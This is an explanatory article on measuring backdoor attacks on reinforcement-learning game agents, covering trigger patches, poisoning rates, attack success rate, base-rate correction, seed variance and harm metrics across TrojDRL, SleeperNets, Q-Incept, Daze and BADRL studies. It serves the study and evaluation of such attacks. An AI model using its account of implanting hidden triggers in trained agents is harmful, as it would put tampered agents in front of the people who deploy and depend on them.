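# Measuring backdoor attacks on game-playing agents: attack success rate, benign return and variation across training seeds

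## What is a backdoored game-playing agent, and what has to be measured?

A backdoored game-playing agent is a program that has learned to play a game well but whose training someone tampered with. When the screen looks ordinary, it plays like any other trained agent. When a particular pattern appears, such as a small patch in one corner, it makes a move the attacker chose in advance, regardless of how that move affects the game. Researchers study these agents mostly on old Atari games, which have few possible moves and a score that clearly shows how well an agent plays.

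Researchers judge an attack by two numbers: how often the trigger pattern makes the agent play the attacker's chosen move, and how well the agent plays when the pattern is absent. Each number is an average over many games and several separately trained agents, so readers need to know how researchers calculate it to interpret the published figures.

### Learning to play Breakout

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by a score. In the game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, which documents the standard software version of the game, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), right and left. At every time step the agent receives an observation, here a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, and picks one of the four actions.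 These actions are discrete, meaning they come from a short fixed list, whereas a robot arm that can turn by any angle has continuous actions.

After each action, the game gives the agent a reward. In Breakout, the reward is a brick's point value if the ball has just destroyed it, and zero otherwise. An episode, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one game, from the first serve to the loss of the fifth life. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, which in Breakout is the final score.

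During training, most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor, a number slightly below one, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a brick that falls 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as one that falls immediately. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, says that practitioners often aim for the undiscounted total but use discount factors in their estimates.

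The agent's policy is its rule for turning an observation into an action. When actions are discrete, the policy gives each one a probability. If the ball is dropping to the right of the paddle, a good Breakout agent might assign 0.93 to "right", 0.04 to "do nothing", 0.02 to "left" and 0.01 to "fire", then sample its action from those probabilities. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from then on if it keeps following its policy. The value is low when the ball is about to slip past the paddle, and high when the ball has broken through the wall and is bouncing around behind it.

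Three training algorithms recur in work on backdoors. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return that would follow each possible action, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih, Badia and colleagues introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), runs many copies of the game in parallel and uses them all to update a shared policy and a shared value estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), also adjusts the policy directly, but removes the incentive for an update to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as a fifth. The choice of algorithm matters slightly for measurement because PPO and A3C agents assign a probability to each action,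 whereas a DQN agent that always follows its highest estimate puts all the probability on one action.

### Trigger, target action and poisoning rate

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, presented what they believed to be the first attack of this kind on reinforcement learning. Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen, in a shade that stood out from the background. An observation with the patch is called a triggered state, and the one move the attacker wants in every triggered state is called the target action. To teach the agent this response, the attacker adds the patch to a few observations during training and changes the rewards that go with them. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker also overrides some of the agent's moves.

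The poisoning rate is the share of training states that an attacker alters. Kiourti and colleagues needed to alter as few as 20,000 of 80 million states to implant a backdoor, a rate of 0.025%. Attackers want a low rate because each altered state gives someone another chance to notice the attack.

Poisoning rates are hard to compare because training lengths differ and a rate may not count every step the attack alters. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) inserted their trigger, a 6-by-6 checkerboard, in 0.3% of time steps on Atari games, twelve times the TrojDRL rate. But they trained their Breakout agents for only 15 million steps, which gives roughly 45,000 triggered states, a little over twice as many as in TrojDRL. Their attack, Daze, also leaves the rewards unchanged and instead makes the game carry out random moves for a while if the agent ignores the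 trigger. The 0.3% excludes these disturbed steps, which make up another 0.19% of training on Breakout.

The attacker wants the agent to take the target action whenever the trigger appears, and otherwise to play as well as a clean agent, meaning one trained without interference. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) calls the first aim attack success and the second attack stealth. In this literature, "stealth" means only that the agent's scores without the trigger are close to those of a clean agent. Examining something other than the score might still reveal the backdoor.

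Achieving only one of these aims is of little use. An agent that takes the target action in every state, triggered or not, has a perfect success rate but cannot play the game. An attack that fails completely is perfectly stealthy, and this happens in practice. When Rathbun and colleagues tested a version of BadRL, an earlier attack, on a simulated motorway-merging task, its agents kept 100% of the clean agent's return, but the attack's success rate was only 0.2%.

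### Why the same code produces different agents

A success rate or a score describes the particular agents that training produced, not the attack in general, because training involves chance. The network starts from random weights, and the agent tries random moves in order to explore. DQN also trains on random samples of its past experience, and some versions of the Atari games occasionally repeat the agent's previous move at random. A training seed is the number that starts the random number generators, so it fixes all these draws. Running the same code with a different seed produces a new, independently trained agent.

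Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) measured how much DQN agents trained on Breakout differ from one training run to the next. They first controlled every source of randomness, including the graphics processor, whose arithmetic can vary slightly between runs even with the same seed. Five runs then produced five identical agents, each averaging 146.7 points at the end of training. Next they let one source vary at a time, training five agents for each. When only the starting weights varied, the average score was 108.6 points and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 47.4. When only the graphics processor's arithmetic varied, the standard deviation was still 15.7.

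Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to what they call a cascading effect. An agent learns from the situations its own moves lead to, so a small early difference changes what it experiences, and therefore what it learns and which moves it makes next. The experiment involved no attacker. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 47, two agents that differ only in their starting weights will typically score about 50 points apart, nearly half the average score. Comparing one backdoored agent with one clean agent would therefore show very little about how much the backdoor lowers the score.

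Even averages over several agents can be misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained ten agents on a simulated running robot with identical settings but different seeds, then split them into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two averages differed so much that a standard statistical test indicated they came from different distributions. On two tasks in the *CRAX* benchmark (2026), the first three runs happened to agree, which produced a narrow margin of error that the next 17 runs contradicted.

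### One measurement from start to finish

Suppose a research team wants to know how well an attack works on Breakout. It trains five clean agents and five backdoored ones, each from its own seed, with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps. It then turns off learning so that the agents don't change during measurement.

First, every agent plays without the trigger, perhaps for 100 episodes each, because a trained agent's score varies from one episode to the next. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) recorded 100 episodes from each of ten agents on several Atari games. In one set, all ten agents had much the same wide distribution of scores. A sample of only a few episodes per agent would have shown differences between the agents that came only from the variation in each agent's own scores.

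If the game has no randomness and the agent always takes its top-rated action, all 100 games will be identical and provide no more information than one. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided this by starting each game from a different position.

One way to test the backdoor is to let the agent play with the trigger patch on the screen, which also shows the backdoor's effect on the score. In Breakout, however, the game does not serve a ball until the player presses "fire", so an agent whose target action is "do nothing" would never start play and the episode would never end. When Kiourti and colleagues measured scores under the trigger, they left it off at the start of the game and after each lost life so that the agent could resume play. In the SleeperNets experiments, Rathbun and colleagues instead measured the success rate by generating an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to every observation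 in it, and calculating the probability that the agent would choose the target action.

The clean agents should also be tested with the trigger. A clean Breakout agent sometimes moves right anyway, so if "right" is the target action, part of any success rate is coincidence. The base rate is the share of triggered states in which a clean agent takes the target action. Kiourti and colleagues make this kind of comparison by counting how often a standard agent takes the target action.

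Finally, the team averages the results, first over each agent's episodes to get one number per agent, and then over the agents. The order matters because games played by the same agent are not independent trials of the attack. If five agents play 100 games each, the team has 500 games but only five independent trials, one for each training run.

The table below uses invented numbers to show what the result might look like. ASR stands for attack success rate, and benign return is the backdoored agent's average score per episode without the trigger.

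| Training run | Clean agent: return | Clean agent: base rate | Backdoored agent: benign return | Backdoored agent: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 24% | 440 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 455 | 31% | 395 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 380 | 22% | 350 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 430 | 27% | 425 | 97.2% |
| 5 | 425 | 26% | 440 | 99.5% |
| **Average** | **420** | **26%** | **410** | **99.0%** |
| **σ** | **27.6** | **3.4%** | **38.2** | **1.1%** |

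Here σ is the standard deviation of the five numbers above it, not of one agent's scores from game to game. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, warns against confusing the two, because researchers can work out how many seeds a claim needs only from the spread across independent runs.

The clean and backdoored agents in the same row are not really a matched pair. Even if both started from the same seed, their training would diverge at the first triggered state, and the cascading effect would widen the difference.

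Published tables usually leave out the individual runs. In their paper on the Daze attack, Rathbun and colleagues report an average and a σ for each attack and game, computed over 100 trajectories and 5 training seeds, with a "No Poisoning" row for the clean agents. In that format, the invented attack would be reported as an ASR of 99.0% (σ 1.1%) and a benign return of 410 (σ 38.2), against 420 (σ 27.6) without poisoning. A reader would probably conclude that the backdoor works almost every time and lowers the benign return by about ten points.

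The first half of that conclusion is reasonably safe, since 99% is far above a base rate of 26%. The second half depends on a single training run, the third, which reached only 350. Three of the five backdoored agents scored above the clean average, and without the third run the backdoored agents would average 425, which is also above it.

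## How is the attack success rate defined and computed?

The 99% in that example is an average of probabilities. The ASR is the mean, over all the observations tested, of the probability that the backdoored agent gives to the target action once the team has added the trigger:

ASR = average over states s of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

In this notation, s is an ordinary game state and δ (delta) adds the trigger, so δ(s) is the triggered state. The target action is a⁺, the backdoored agent's policy is π⁺, and the vertical bar means "given". If the agent's probabilities of taking the target action in three triggered states are 0.99, 1.00 and 0.95, the ASR over those states is their mean, 98%.

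The SleeperNets paper (Rathbun et al., 2024) defines the attacker's aim this way, averaging over training runs as well as states. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025), which introduced the Q-Incept attack, writes the average as a sum over all states divided by their number. The Daze paper (Rathbun et al., 2026) instead minimises an error, 1 − π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), which is the probability of taking any action other than the target action. All three versions measure how likely the agent is to take the target action when the trigger is present.

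The idea of ASR goes back to the "percentage of target action" in TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues compared with the same percentage for a standard agent. The later formula includes only the backdoored policy, so an ASR alone doesn't show how much of the behaviour is due to the backdoor.

An ASR also requires a target action. Kiourti and colleagues tested an untargeted attack too, in which the trigger makes the agent move at random, so ASR cannot be computed for it. A robot with continuous actions will almost never hit a target value exactly, so in the Daze paper, Rathbun and colleagues count its action as a success if every component is within 0.2 of the target.

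### Probabilities, sampled actions and top choices

Suppose a backdoored agent gives the target action a probability of 0.6 in every triggered state. Averaging these probabilities gives an ASR of 60%. Sampling one action in each state and counting how often it is the target action also gives about 60%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points over 1,500 states. But recording only the agent's most likely action gives an ASR of 100%, because the target action is the most likely one in every state.

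The average probability of the target action can also be higher than the success rate computed from the agent's most likely action. If an agent always gives the target action a probability of 0.40 and some other action 0.45, the average is 40%, but the success rate is 0% because the target is never the most likely action.

The right version matches how the agent will play. For an agent that samples its moves, as PPO and A3C agents do in training, the average probability is the rate at which the trigger works. A DQN agent that always takes its highest-rated action scores either zero or one in each state, so all three versions agree. However, an ASR of 90% can mean different things for the two kinds of agent. The sampling agent may have a 10% chance of missing in every state, so an attacker whose trigger fails once can try again. The DQN agent always takes the target action in 90% of states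 and never takes it in the rest, where trying again is useless.

For SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues average the probabilities. The Q-Incept paper's definition of ASR omits the target action, evidently by mistake, because the attacker's objective earlier in the paper includes it. The Daze paper averages probabilities for Atari games but counts each action as a hit or a miss for robots, so its ASRs for the two measure slightly different things.

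Every version of ASR is a rate per time step. If an agent with an ASR of 99% sees the trigger for 100 steps in a row, and its misses are independent, it has only a 37% chance of taking the target action at every step. The main SleeperNets table also rounds to the nearest tenth of a percent, so a printed 100% could mean one miss in 2,000 triggered steps.

### Which states go into the average?

The Daze paper's formula averages over every possible state, counting each equally. That average is impossible to compute for games like Breakout, where the 108 bricks allow about 3 × 10³² patterns of standing and missing bricks (though play can't reach all of them), before counting the positions of the ball and paddle. Researchers therefore average over the states an agent visits while playing, which gives common situations far more weight than rare ones.

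This also limits what a measured ASR can confirm. Rathbun and colleagues prove that an agent that learned perfectly under the SleeperNets attack would take the target action with probability 1 in every triggered state. A measured ASR shows how close a trained agent came to that, but only in the states reached during testing.

The SleeperNets test adds the trigger to observations from a finished episode, so the trigger never affects the game. Each observation therefore tests what the agent would do if the trigger appeared at that moment in otherwise normal play.

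The alternative is to leave the trigger on while the agent plays, as Kiourti and colleagues seem to have done when they counted target actions. Each response to the trigger then affects what the agent sees next. If the target action is "right", the paddle moves to the right-hand wall and stays there, the ball soon drops past it, and most later observations show the paddle against the wall. The resulting ASR could be higher than with a recorded episode if the backdoor works well in that position, or lower if the agent rarely saw that position in training.

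Both methods are valid. Using a recorded episode suits an attacker who shows the trigger for an instant at a chosen moment, while leaving the trigger on suits one who sticks a patch on the screen and leaves it there.

The attack success rate can also depend on which frames contain the trigger. Atari agents usually see the last few frames together, so they can tell which way objects are moving. TrojDRL put the patch only in the newest frame, while SleeperNets put it in all four. A patch that appeared on a real screen and stayed there would be in only the newest frame at first, and in all four after four frames. An agent that learned to respond to one of these patterns might respond less reliably to the other.

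The choice of test states can also favour one attack over another. BadRL, the earlier attack with an ASR of only 0.2% on the motorway-merging task, inserts its trigger during training only when the target action would do serious damage. Rathbun and colleagues tested it, like the others, by adding the trigger to every observation, so most of the test states were of a kind in which BadRL would not have inserted it. Testing only in dangerous states might have given BadRL a higher ASR, or it might have made no difference, because such states are so rare on that task that BadRL poisoned very little of the training.

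Researchers may also leave some states out. Kiourti and colleagues switched off the trigger at the start of a game and after each lost life, usually for about two states. They describe this rule for their measurements of the score but don't say whether it also applied when they counted target actions. If it did, the count left out the moments when a Breakout agent has a strong reason to press only "fire".

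### A ten-step example

The table below shows an invented example of ten consecutive steps in a game like Breakout. The agent played these steps without the trigger, and the team then added the trigger to each observation. The target action is "right".

| Step | Situation | Probability of "right" with the trigger | Most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of game, no ball yet | 0.10 | Fire |
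| 2 | Still no ball | 0.30 | Fire |
| 3 | Ball falling to the right | 0.95 | Right |
| 4 | Ball bouncing off the paddle | 0.90 | Right |
| 5 | Ball falling to the left | 0.60 | Right |
| 6 | Ball falling further to the left | 0.55 | Right |
| 7 | Ball slipping past the paddle | 0.90 | Right |
| 8 | Life lost, no ball | 0.10 | Fire |
| 9 | Still no ball | 0.30 | Fire |
| 10 | Ball in play again | 0.90 | Right |

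The ten probabilities add up to 5.6, so the ASR is 56%. If the team instead counts the states where "right" is the most likely action, it finds six out of ten, and the ASR is 60%. If the team excludes the two states at the start and the two after the lost life, the remaining six probabilities average 80% and "right" is the most likely action in all six, so the ASR is 80% by the first method and 100% by the second.

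| | All ten states | Without the four serving states |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 56% | 80% |
| Most likely action | 60% | 100% |

The same agent playing the same game has an attack success rate (ASR) of 56% or 100%, depending on two decisions that a paper could easily leave out.

The example exaggerates the effect of the exclusion, because serving takes up four of the example's ten steps. In a recorded game of 1,500 steps with five lives, the rule would remove about ten states and could change the ASR by at most 0.7 percentage points. The rule matters more when the trigger stays on during play, because the agent then loses its lives quickly and spends a larger share of the game waiting to serve.

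### Averaging over episodes and choosing when to measure

Suppose an agent plays two episodes. One lasts 1,900 steps, with an average probability of 99% for the target action, and the other lasts 100 steps, with an average of 50%. The ASR is 96.6% if every time step counts equally, but 74.5% if each episode counts equally.

Averaging by step suits an attacker who might strike at any moment of play. Averaging by episode gives short games more influence, and in Breakout short games are usually the ones that went badly. In both the Q-Incept and the Daze papers, Rathbun and colleagues average over 100 trajectories and five training seeds, which suggests an average by episode but could also mean an average over all the steps in those trajectories. They have released the code for both papers, so anyone who wants to reproduce a figure exactly can check which average it uses.

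The simplest way to measure the ASR is to finish training, freeze the agent and test it, but the attacker may also want to know the ASR during training. In the SleeperNets experiments, Rathbun and colleagues also used the ASR to control the attacks. Every attack skipped its poisoning whenever the current ASR was 100%, which reduced the number of altered states, and resumed poisoning if the ASR fell below 100%.

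An ASR measured under these conditions describes a backdoor that the attacker is still maintaining. It doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive if the developer kept training the agent after the attacker left. Under these conditions, the choice of reading also matters. An agent whose last five readings are 100%, 97%, 100%, 92% and 99% could be reported as having an ASR of 100% (the best), 99% (the last) or 97.6% (the average).

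Researchers can also choose which settings' results to report. For the SleeperNets comparison, Rathbun and colleagues trained each attack with two sizes of reward change and put the best results in the main table. For one attack on Breakout, the two settings gave ASRs of 40.8% and 99.3%, and the main table shows 99.3%. The choice is defensible, because a real attacker would tune the attack too, and the appendix gives both figures. But the better of two results is on average higher than a typical one, so a developer who wants to know how often such attacks work in practice would need both figures.

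### The base rate and how to correct for it

Even a perfectly computed ASR includes the coincidences that the base rate, b, measures in clean agents.

There is a simple way to remove them. Suppose that in each triggered state the backdoor takes over with probability c, and the agent then takes the target action. Otherwise the agent plays as a clean agent would, and takes the target action anyway with probability b. The success rate is then

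ASR = c + (1 − c) × b

and solving for c gives

c = (ASR − b) / (1 − b)

Examiners use the same formula to correct multiple-choice tests for guessing. The result is 0 if the backdoored agent takes the target action as often as a clean agent does, and 1 if it always takes the target action.

Suppose the target action in Breakout is No-Op (do nothing), which a clean agent chooses in 60% of states because the ball is often far away. An attack with an ASR of 80% then has a corrected rate of (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 50%. If the target action were "fire", which a clean agent might choose in 1% of states, the same ASR would give a corrected rate of 79.8%. Both attacks would have the same ASR in a table, although the first backdoor takes over in half of the states and the second in four-fifths.

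In Breakout, the target action was "right" in the SleeperNets paper but No-Op in the Q-Incept and Daze papers. Rathbun and colleagues found Breakout by far the easiest of their seven environments to poison with Q-Incept and competing attacks, and suggest that this is because a player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. A clean agent probably stands still often for the same reason, so part of the apparent ease may come from a high base rate of No-Op.

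Coincidence can't explain an ASR of 100%, however. The correction multiplies the share of misses by 1 / (1 − b), and a perfect score has no misses. With a base rate of 60%, an ASR of 99% becomes 97.5%, but an ASR of 90% falls to 75%. The base rate therefore matters most when an attack works only moderately well, or when researchers compare attacks with different target actions.

The base rate has to be measured, because one divided by the number of actions can be far too high an estimate. In one of the Q-Incept experiments, on the game Frogger, a competing attack with the target action "move down" had an ASR of 0.00%. An Atari controller has 18 possible inputs, so an agent choosing among them at random would have scored at least 5.6%. Those agents weren't clean, but clean ones would plausibly score low too, because the aim in Frogger is to cross the road upwards and a good player seldom goes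 back.

The base rate should be measured on clean agents with the trigger on the screen. Kiourti and colleagues require a clean agent to score about the same with and without the trigger, to distinguish a planted backdoor from a sensitivity that any agent might have. The same reasoning applies to actions. If a bright patch in the corner made ordinary agents move right more often, a base rate for that action measured without the patch would be too low, and the patch's ordinary effect would be wrongly attributed to the attack.

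Testing the backdoored agent without the trigger is a useful extra check. The team can take a recorded episode and compare the probability of the target action in each state before and after adding the trigger. This shows in which states the backdoor works. The correction formula can't show this because it assumes that the backdoor is equally likely to take over whatever the agent would otherwise have done. A clean agent is still needed, because a backdoored agent that always moves right would show no change when the trigger was added, and only comparing it with a clean agent would reveal that training had gone wrong.

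The recent papers make these comparisons hard. In their tables for DQN agents, the Q-Incept and Daze papers both list unpoisoned agents but enter "N/A" for their ASR. The formula still applies to these agents, because one can add the trigger to their observations and measure the probability of the target action.

### An experiment that starts from chance

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) shows what reporting a base rate adds. It studies a different kind of agent, trained by behavioural cloning, which learns by imitating recorded demonstrations and receives no rewards. The paper tests the agent on Car Racing, a driving game with five actions: do nothing, gas, brake, left and right. The demonstrations came from a PPO agent that already drove well.

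The attack added a red 3-by-3-pixel patch to some frames in which the demonstrator pressed gas, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The researchers varied the share of gas frames with the patch from 0% to 100% and trained new agents at each level. They measured the backdoor control rate, which they define as the proportion of times the patch makes the agent press gas. Each point on their graph is an average over five training seeds, with ten test drives per seed.

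The graph starts at 0%, where training involved no patches, so it also shows the base rate. The control rate starts at chance level, reaches about 100% once 5% of the gas frames carry the patch, and stays there for the rest of the graph. The driving score holds up until the attacker has altered 70% to 80% of the gas frames, and collapses at 100%. The control rate alone would not show this collapse. A likely reason for it is that those agents never saw the demonstrator press gas without a patch on the screen, so they never learned to do it.

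Kalra and colleagues also compared the red patch with a patch of fixed random noise, which is harder to see. With 5% of gas frames altered and ten seeds, the control rate was 96.45% for the red patch and 80.35% for the noise patch. Agents trained with no patch had a control rate of 30.80%, well above the 20% that five equally likely actions would give. The training data suggest an even higher baseline, because the demonstrator must have pressed gas in about 46% of all frames, given that 5% of the gas frames made up 2.31% of the whole dataset.

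The next table applies the correction with each of these three base rates.

| Base rate used | b | Red patch, corrected | Noise patch, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely actions | 20.0% | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Agents trained with no patch | 30.8% | 94.9% | 71.6% |
| Demonstrator's use of gas | 46.2% | 93.4% | 63.5% |

The corrected attack success rate for the red patch is about 95% whichever base rate is used. The rate for the noise patch varies by 12 percentage points depending on the base rate, and the gap between the two patches grows from 16 points before correction to between 20 and 30 points after it.

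The measured rate of 30.8% is the best of the three because it comes from trained agents in the game itself, but it also varies. In a second comparison in the same paper, agents trained with no patch pressed gas only 22.33% of the time. The researchers don't specify whether the patch was on the screen when they tested these agents, so neither figure is certain to be a strict base rate, which requires clean agents to face the same triggered states as the backdoored ones.

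## How much damage does the trigger do to the game?

An agent can obey every trigger without doing any worse in the game. In Breakout, the ball takes roughly 20 steps to return after it bounces off the paddle, so a player forced to stand still for the first few steps can usually reach it in time. In Frogger, one wrong step can get the frog hit by a car. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the agent obeys the trigger, so it counts each of these forced moves as one success, regardless of how much the move harms the agent's game.

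Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, give a formula for that cost, which they call the attack value of a state:

attack value of s = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, target action)

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly from then on. Suppose a perfect Breakout player expects 200 more points. If the ball is on its way up, standing still for one step leaves the expected return at 200, so the attack value is zero. If the ball is about to drop just out of reach, standing still loses a life and might cut the expected return to 160, for an attack value of 40. An agent could obey the trigger in 99% of states and lose few points if the other 1% were the states with high attack values.

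Rathbun and colleagues evaluate Q-Incept by its ASR and its benign return, neither of which includes the agent's score while the trigger is on. Those metrics may be enough for an attacker who wants one particular move at one particular moment, but an attacker who wants the agent to lose needs to measure how much the trigger lowers its score.

### The performance gap

The simplest measure of harm is the performance gap, which Kiourti and colleagues define as the clean agent's return without the trigger minus the backdoored agent's return with it. If clean agents average 420 points without the trigger and backdoored agents average 12 with it, the gap is 408 points.

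The whole gap is due to the backdoor only if the trigger does not hurt clean agents' performance. It did not in Kiourti and colleagues' Atari experiments. If the clean agents' score had dropped from 420 to 300 when the patch appeared, 120 of the 408 points could have come from an ordinary sensitivity to bright patches.

A large gap can also come from bad training. Suppose the backdoored agents score only 50 points without the trigger and 12 with it. The gap is still 408, but the trigger accounts for just 38 points of it, and bad training accounts for the other 370. Papers therefore need to report the benign return alongside the performance gap. The gap is also measured in game points, so a gap of 40 is nearly the largest possible in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, but a small one in Breakout.

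### Time to failure

Kiourti and colleagues also measured how quickly the trigger makes the agent fail. They switched the trigger on at a random moment in a game and left it on until the agent lost a life. The time to failure is the number of triggered states this took. For comparison, they counted the states from a random moment to the next lost life without the trigger. The table gives both for Breakout, with standard deviations in brackets.

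| Agent | States to a lost life, trigger on | States to a lost life, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 723 (371) | 613 (364) |
| Targeted attack, attacker overrides moves in training | 24 (12) | 660 (472) |
| Targeted attack, no overriding | 26 (12) | 621 (463) |
| Untargeted attack | 20 (14) | 741 (549) |

The clean agent survived slightly longer with the trigger on, by 110 states, but that is less than a third of either standard deviation, so the trigger evidently did it no harm. The backdoored agents lost a life about 24 to 37 times sooner with the trigger than without it.

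Hits of the ball are 20 states apart, and a random starting point falls, on average, about halfway between two hits, so an agent that always missed the next ball would last little more than 10 states. A time to failure of 24 states suggests that the agent often returns one ball by luck before it misses.

Time to failure is easy to interpret because it is how long an attacker must keep the patch on the screen. But it requires an event that counts as failure. Pong has no lives, so researchers would have to choose another event, such as conceding a point. The measure also leaves out the score and everything after the first lost life, so it would not detect a backdoor that made the agent play safely but rarely hit a brick.

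### The attack effectiveness rate

To compare games with different scoring, researchers turn the performance gap into a percentage. Cui and colleagues call it the attack effectiveness rate (AER) and measure it against a normally trained agent:

AER = (clean return − triggered return) / clean return

With a clean return of 420 and a triggered return of 12, the AER is 97.1%. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for the average drop in return compared with "the benign episode", which could mean either the clean agent's play or the backdoored agent's play without the trigger. The choice of baseline matters when the attack has already weakened the agent. In the paper's table, the agent backdoored with TrojDRL on the game Qbert keeps 78.04% of the clean return when the trigger is absent, and the AER is 75.35%. If the clean agent is the baseline,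 the triggered agent retains 24.65% of the clean return, so the trigger removes only 68.4% of the backdoored agent's untriggered return.

Vyas and colleagues tested four attacks on six Atari games. They developed two of the attacks themselves. TrojanentRL hides in a software component that stores the agent's experience during training, and InfrectroRL alters the weights of a trained agent. Here are their figures for three of the games.

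| Attack | Breakout: ASR | Breakout: AER | Space Invaders: ASR | Space Invaders: AER | Beam Rider: ASR | Beam Rider: AER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 26.90% | 53.13% | 26.80% | 72.63% | 100.00% | 93.45% |
| BadRL | 89.92% | 95.43% | 99.84% | 95.68% | 100.00% | 80.35% |
| TrojanentRL | 29.86% | 40.80% | 23.46% | 77.89% | 100.00% | 92.20% |
| InfrectroRL | 99.86% | 98.67% | 100.00% | 73.41% | 100.00% | 75.63% |

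On Space Invaders, InfrectroRL's agents took the target action every time and lost 73.41% of their return. TrojanentRL's agents took it less than a quarter of the time but lost slightly more of their return.

Part of the explanation is that a player can score in some games by repeating one move. A Space Invaders player who only fires will still hit some of the aliens passing overhead. Vyas and colleagues tested InfrectroRL against a defence called SHINE, which failed to stop the attack. The agent still averaged 190 points on Space Invaders, where an ordinary agent gets about 600, and 5 on Breakout. An agent that always obeys the trigger therefore loses a smaller share of its score on Space Invaders than on Breakout.

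A trigger can also make an agent lose without making it take the attacker's target action. Breakout has four actions, so TrojDRL's ASR of 26.90% is close to the 25% that random moves would produce. A trigger that only confused the agent could give a similar ASR and still ruin its game, as the untargeted attack did in the time-to-failure test. However, the AER of 53.13% in this example is doubtful. Cui and colleagues report an AER of 3.13% for TrojDRL on Breakout. Their table has the same figure for play without the trigger (94.86% of the clean return), so one of the two tables probably has a digit wrong. If 3.13% is correct, the trigger had almost no effect, and the ASR is the rate at which the agent would choose the target action anyway.

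In the Beam Rider column, four attacks with an ASR of 100% have AERs from 75.63% to 93.45%. Two agents that take the same action at every step play the same game, apart from the game's own randomness, however they were trained. The differences must therefore come from the target action, the times at which the trigger appeared, or the clean score in the formula. The clean score is a plausible cause, because the TrojanentRL agents trained for 80 million steps and the InfrectroRL agents for 10 million, with a different algorithm. But if it were the only cause, one clean agent would have to score about three times as much as the other.

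Percentage losses are also hard to interpret when scores can be negative. An agent that goes from winning Pong by 21 points to losing by 21 has lost 200% of its return. Vyas and colleagues list 100% for several attacks on Pong, so they presumably capped the figure or shifted the scale.

*BAFFLE* (2022), a study of backdoors in agents that learn from recorded data, avoids this problem by rescaling. The researchers set the best clean agent's return to 1 and the return of an agent trained to do as badly as possible to 0, then computed the percentage fall in the rescaled return. This works well for competent agents but exaggerates small changes in bad ones. In Half-Cheetah, a task where a simulated robot has to run, the limits were 4,706 and −374. One agent never learned to run and scored −300. With the trigger on for 20 steps, it scored −325. This drop of 25 points on a scale of 5,080 counts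 as a fall of 33.8%, because the agent started only 74 points above the lower limit.

### When the attacker wants failure, not a particular move

An untargeted attack has no ASR, but every measure of harm still applies to it. In the table of Breakout lifetimes above, the untargeted agent, which moved at random when the patch appeared, lost a life about as quickly as the targeted agents.

In a two-player game, the natural measure is how often the agent wins. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) studied contests between simulated robots in which the trigger is something the opponent does, such as standing still for a moment, so the attacker doesn't need to alter what the victim sees. The backdoor makes the victim carry out whatever series of moves leads it to fail fastest.

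A backdoor that made the agent take no action would have been a poor choice. In Run to Goal, where each robot tries to reach a finish line behind the other, a motionless four-legged robot still blocks its opponent's path. Across four contests, agents trained to fail lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than agents that took no action.

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. These contests can end in ties, so the last column below shows how much this drop changes if a tie counts as half a win.

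| Contest | Change in win rate | Change in loss rate | Change with ties as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged robots | −26.1 points | +28.8 points | −27.5 points |
| Run to Goal, two-legged robots | −37.2 points | −31.4 points | −2.9 points |
| You Shall Not Pass | −32.9 points | +32.9 points | −32.9 points |
| Sumo | −17.2 points | +4.7 points | −11.0 points |

The trigger reduced the victim's win rate most in Run to Goal with two-legged robots, but it also made the opponent win less often. Ties rose from 0.7% to 69.3% of games, and the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%. This is the best of the four results for an attacker who only wants to stop the victim from winning, but an attacker who wants to win would do better not to use the trigger.

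Other researchers count an attack as successful when the agent reaches a particular bad outcome. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) introduces four environments for research on countering backdoors. Three are grid worlds, and the fourth is a driving task with continuous actions. In LavaWorld, a backdoored agent that sees the trigger is meant to walk into a lava square instead of going to the green goal. In Colorful Memory, it is meant to pick the wrong one of two objects. The measure is the share of episodes that end the way the attacker wants, whatever path the agent takes.

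Ashcraft and colleagues also showed the trigger to clean agents in three of the environments, which gives a base rate for the bad outcome. In Colorful Memory, clean agents picked the wrong object in 2% to 5% of episodes, while backdoored agents did so in 100%. In the driving task, clean agents touched a red circle, the bad outcome, in 3% to 4% of episodes, while backdoored agents did so in 98%.

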